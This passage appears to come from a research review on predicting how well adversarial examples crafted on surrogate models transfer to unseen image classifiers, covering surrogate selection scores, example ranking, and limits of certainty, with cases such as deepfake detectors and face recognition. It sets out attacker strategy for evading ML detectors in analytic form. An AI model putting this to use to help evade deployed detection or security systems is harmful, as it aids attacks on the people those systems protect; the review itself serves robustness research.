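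With AutoAttack, the success rate rose most, by 22.3 percentage points, when the surrogate and target used the same standard network. With an attack that averages over small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, it rose most when they shared the same pretraining (21.3 points) or the same training data (19.0 points). A similarity score computed with one of these attacks could therefore lead to the wrong choice of surrogate for the other.

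More basically, an attacker can't compute all of SAT, because half of it requires making adversarial examples on the target model, which takes the target's parameters. As a shortcut for adding a new model to their map, Hwang and colleagues suggest making adversarial examples only on the new model and testing them on the others. This one-way score correlates with the full score at 0.82. It helps the new model's owner, but an attacker can only compute the opposite half, by making examples on surrogates and submitting them to the target, which is already a transfer attack.

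### Four forecasts an attacker might want

"Predicting transfer" can mean any of these:

- estimating the average rate at which adversarial examples from one surrogate will fool the target model
- ranking several surrogates by how well they will transfer to that target
- ranking adversarial examples by how likely each is to transfer
- being certain that one particular adversarial example will work.

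An attacker can rank surrogates correctly without estimating their transfer rates accurately, for example if every estimate is twice the true rate. An attacker can also correctly estimate that 40% of images will succeed on average without knowing which ones.

### Estimating the average rate

Researchers can fit average transfer rates well for models they have already tested. Zhang and colleagues did this with regressions, and Klause and Bunzel with a decision tree, but neither group showed that its formula works on a target model that was not used in the fitting.

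The results on deepfake detectors are a step towards forecasting transfer, because an attacker may know or guess which network and training data a detector uses. Average success was 7.2% with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the other attack, so an increase of around 20 points is large. But these are average effects within one set of detectors, and a new detector might not follow them. Mamede and colleagues have released all their pairwise results, so somebody could fit a formula to the results for all but one detector and then try to predict that detector's rates. Hwang and colleagues could run a similar test with their 13 components by leaving out whole models.

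### Choosing a surrogate

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon studied the choice of surrogate directly. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023), they compare three attacks by how far each must move an image to fool the target. A direct attack uses the target model's parameters. A query attack uses only the labels that the target returns, over 2,000 queries. A transfer attack takes its direction from a surrogate and moves the image along it until the target's answer changes. If $\bar d_w$, $\bar d_q$ and $\bar d_s$ are the average distances for the three attacks, their transfer score is

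$$T = \frac{\bar d_s - \bar d_q}{\bar d_w - \bar d_q}$$

The score is 1 if the transfer attack is as good as a direct one and 0 if only as good as the query attack. Suppose the direct attack needs a distance of 0.2 and the query attack needs 10. A surrogate whose transfer attack needs 4 scores 0.61, and one whose attack needs 14 scores −0.41. Dividing by the gap between the direct and query attacks makes the score less dependent on how robust the target is.

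Maho and colleagues compared three ways to choose a surrogate, using 48 ImageNet models and 100 images that every model classified correctly. They excluded surrogates from the target's own family, which left about 45 candidates for each target.

In the table, the first row after random choice uses agreement on ordinary inputs. The attacker sends the target 200 unaltered images and measures the statistical dependence between the target's answers and each surrogate's. For the next row, the attacker doesn't use the target, but makes an adversarial example on each surrogate, tests it on the rest of the collection, and picks the surrogate whose example fools the other models with the smallest change. FiT, the paper's proposed method, multiplies the two scores. The columns are three attacks designed to transfer well.

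| How the attacker picks the surrogate | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Agreement with the target model | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| Transfer to the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Both (FiT) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

With a random surrogate, the average transfer attack did worse than querying the target. Choosing the surrogate by its agreement with the target on ordinary images clearly helped, which is some of the best evidence that an attacker can use a similarity measure in practice. Choosing it by how well its attacks transferred to the attacker's other models helped more and needed no preliminary queries. Adding agreement to that transfer test improved the result by only 0.02 or 0.03, so most of the useful information was about the surrogate and the image rather than the surrogate's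 resemblance to the target. The comparison slightly favors the transfer test, because it picks a surrogate for each image, while agreement picks one for all images.

Some surrogates transferred well or badly to almost every target. A small distilled transformer, PiT-small, transferred well to all of them, while DPN-68b always did badly. Even so, the surrogate that was best overall for a target was not the best one for about 40% of images.

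Using several surrogates made it less important to choose them well. With DI, attacking three random surrogates together scored 0.43, slightly more than attacking one chosen by FiT. Three chosen by FiT scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the best three in hindsight.

All these scores assume that the attacker stops exactly where the target's answer changes. In practice, finding that point takes a few more queries for every image, so an attacker who gets only one try would not achieve these scores. Almost all of the 48 models came from one public library, so the attacker's collection resembled the target models more than it might in a real attack.

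The set of available surrogates can limit an attacker as much as the method of choosing among them. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* models attack and defence as a game. Allowing the attacker to use a defended surrogate as well as undefended ones multiplied the expected accuracy loss by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

Mamede and colleagues show how much an attacker could gain from better choices. For each image, they picked the most successful combination of surrogate and attack after seeing the results. Attacks succeeded on 64.5% of images, even when they excluded surrogates that shared the target's network or were trained on all its manipulated training images. Because this gives the attacker 60 or 80 tries at each image, the figure measures how vulnerable the detectors are, not how well anyone predicted which combination would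 work.

### Does transfer depend on the image?

Katzir and Elovici argue that average rates are of little use to an attacker who can't risk failing. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for example, would not accept a 20% chance of detection. They conclude that predicting whether a given adversarial example will fool a specific target model is "practically impossible". *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites this conclusion as a reason to test transfer under different levels of knowledge about the target.

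In their first experiment, Katzir and Elovici gave the attacker nearly every advantage. The surrogate and 100 target models were MNIST classifiers with the same architecture, training data and training algorithm, and differed only in their initial weights. Using the surrogate, they made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images. For every example, they recorded the expected transfer rate, the share of the 100 target models that it fooled.

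The average rate was 8%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across all 100,000 examples. Among examples made from the same image, the standard deviation averaged only 0.02, so transfer depended far more on the image than on the perturbation. Katzir and Elovici take this as a sign that transfer is local and hard to predict. But it also suggests that transfer can be predicted from other examples of the same image, because an attacker who finds that one example transfers to many models can expect others from that image to do so too.

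The average is low partly because the attack moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves the altered image very close to it, where adversarial examples usually transfer poorly. Hwang and colleagues used an attack that usually goes well past the boundary, and found transfer rates of almost 70% between networks that differed only in their initial weights.

The second experiment used VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, with 100 images and 100 adversarial examples per image. The average transfer rate rose to 36%, the overall standard deviation to 0.45, and the average standard deviation within an image to 0.19. Different perturbations of the same image often fooled different sets of target models.

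These figures imply that prediction was easier than Katzir and Elovici suggest. Let $p$ be an example's expected transfer rate. From the mean and standard deviation, the average of $p(1-p)$ is

$$0.36 - 0.36^2 - 0.45^2 \approx 0.028$$

That is possible only if most examples fooled either nearly all the target models or nearly none. An attacker who knew $p$ for each example and always guessed the more common outcome would be wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. This is never more than $2p(1-p)$, so the average error would be at most about 6%, compared with 36% for always guessing "no transfer". An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data, as this experiment assumes, could estimate $p$ by training more copies. However, the reported standard deviation is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that perfect transfer was extremely rare, so the calculation deserves some caution.

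The third experiment added a second surrogate that also differed only in its initial weights. Katzir and Elovici attacked both surrogates with the same settings and checked whether corresponding examples had the same outcome. The outcomes matched in 80% of cases for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer. When they left out examples that fooled no target model with either surrogate, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. The surrogate's random initial weights clearly affect transfer. But the two surrogates produced different perturbations, so the disagreement doesn't show that either perturbation's outcome was unpredictable. To test that, the attacker would try each perturbation on more models.

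In the fourth experiment, the attacker did not know what kind of model to expect. Katzir and Elovici tested the MNIST examples on 100 random forests and fooled them 74% of the time on average. An example's success rate against the forests correlated at only 0.24 with its success rate against the neural networks. This is their strongest evidence against prediction, since the attacker would have learned very little about the forests from tests on neural networks.

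### Ranking adversarial examples

Elovici also worked on a study that is much more optimistic. Levy, Amit and colleagues, in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2022), treat the unknown target model as a random draw from all the models it could be. The attacker makes adversarial examples on one surrogate and tries them on $n$ others. The score of an example $x'$ with right label $y$ is

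$$S(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1 - p_j(y \mid x')\big)$$

where $p_j(y \mid x')$ is the probability that model $j$ gives to the right label. With three test models, counting successes would produce only four possible scores, so many examples would tie. Using probabilities separates them.

Levy and colleagues used three test models and, except with vision transformers, made sure the target's architecture differed from those of all the attacker's models. The table gives untargeted success rates for PGD examples made on a ResNet-18 and tested on a Swin transformer.

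| Images | All examples | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 28.2% | 79.4% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.6% | 50.5% | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| Road signs | 2.6% | 13.0% | 26.3% | 36.8% |

On ImageNet, the top 5% succeeded at least 93% of the time in all 25 combinations of surrogate and target model. The result for road signs looks poor mostly because so few examples transferred. All of those that did ranked in the top 10%, but even a perfect ranking would have given the top 5% a success rate of only 52.6%. The top 5% contained only about 20 images, so the road-sign result is also imprecise.

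When Levy and colleagues ranked images without the test models, using the surrogate's own confidence or how much random noise changed that confidence, the ranking was useful in only 45 of 100 combinations, and then only for the top-ranked image.

The method works best for an attacker who can choose the image. A malware author can pick the program that is easiest to disguise, but someone who wants to alter one patient's scan can't switch to another patient. For attackers limited to one image, Levy and colleagues made 27 perturbations of each image and picked the perturbation with the highest score. This raised transfer only modestly, as one would expect if the image matters more than the perturbation.

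So Katzir and Elovici are wrong if "impossible to predict" means that an attacker can do no better than the average rate. The ranking also doesn't require a model that closely resembles the target. It finds images that many models get wrong after an attack, so it gives more information about the images than about any pair of models. But a high rank doesn't give the probability of success. The top 5% succeeded 95% of the time on ImageNet and 37% on road signs, and an attacker could not have known from the ranking alone which rate to expect.

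### Being certain of one attack

Katzir and Elovici are right that an attacker who can't see or query the target can't be certain whether a particular adversarial example will transfer to it. Two models that differ only in their initial weights can produce different outputs for the same example, and the attacker has no way to know which of the two is the target.

An attacker's confidence that an adversarial example will transfer depends on how many models it was tested on and how well they represent the target. If the example fools all $n$ models in a random sample, then with 95% confidence its failure rate on further models of the same kind is at most about $3/n$. For 100 models, that is 3%. For three, the exact limit is 63%, so three successes are weak evidence about one example, even though three models are enough to rank thousands of examples. An attacker could train 100 small networks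 fairly easily, but training 100 ImageNet models would take a lot of compute. The limit holds only if the target comes from the population that the attacker sampled, so a hundred successes on neural networks would not justify the same confidence about a random forest.
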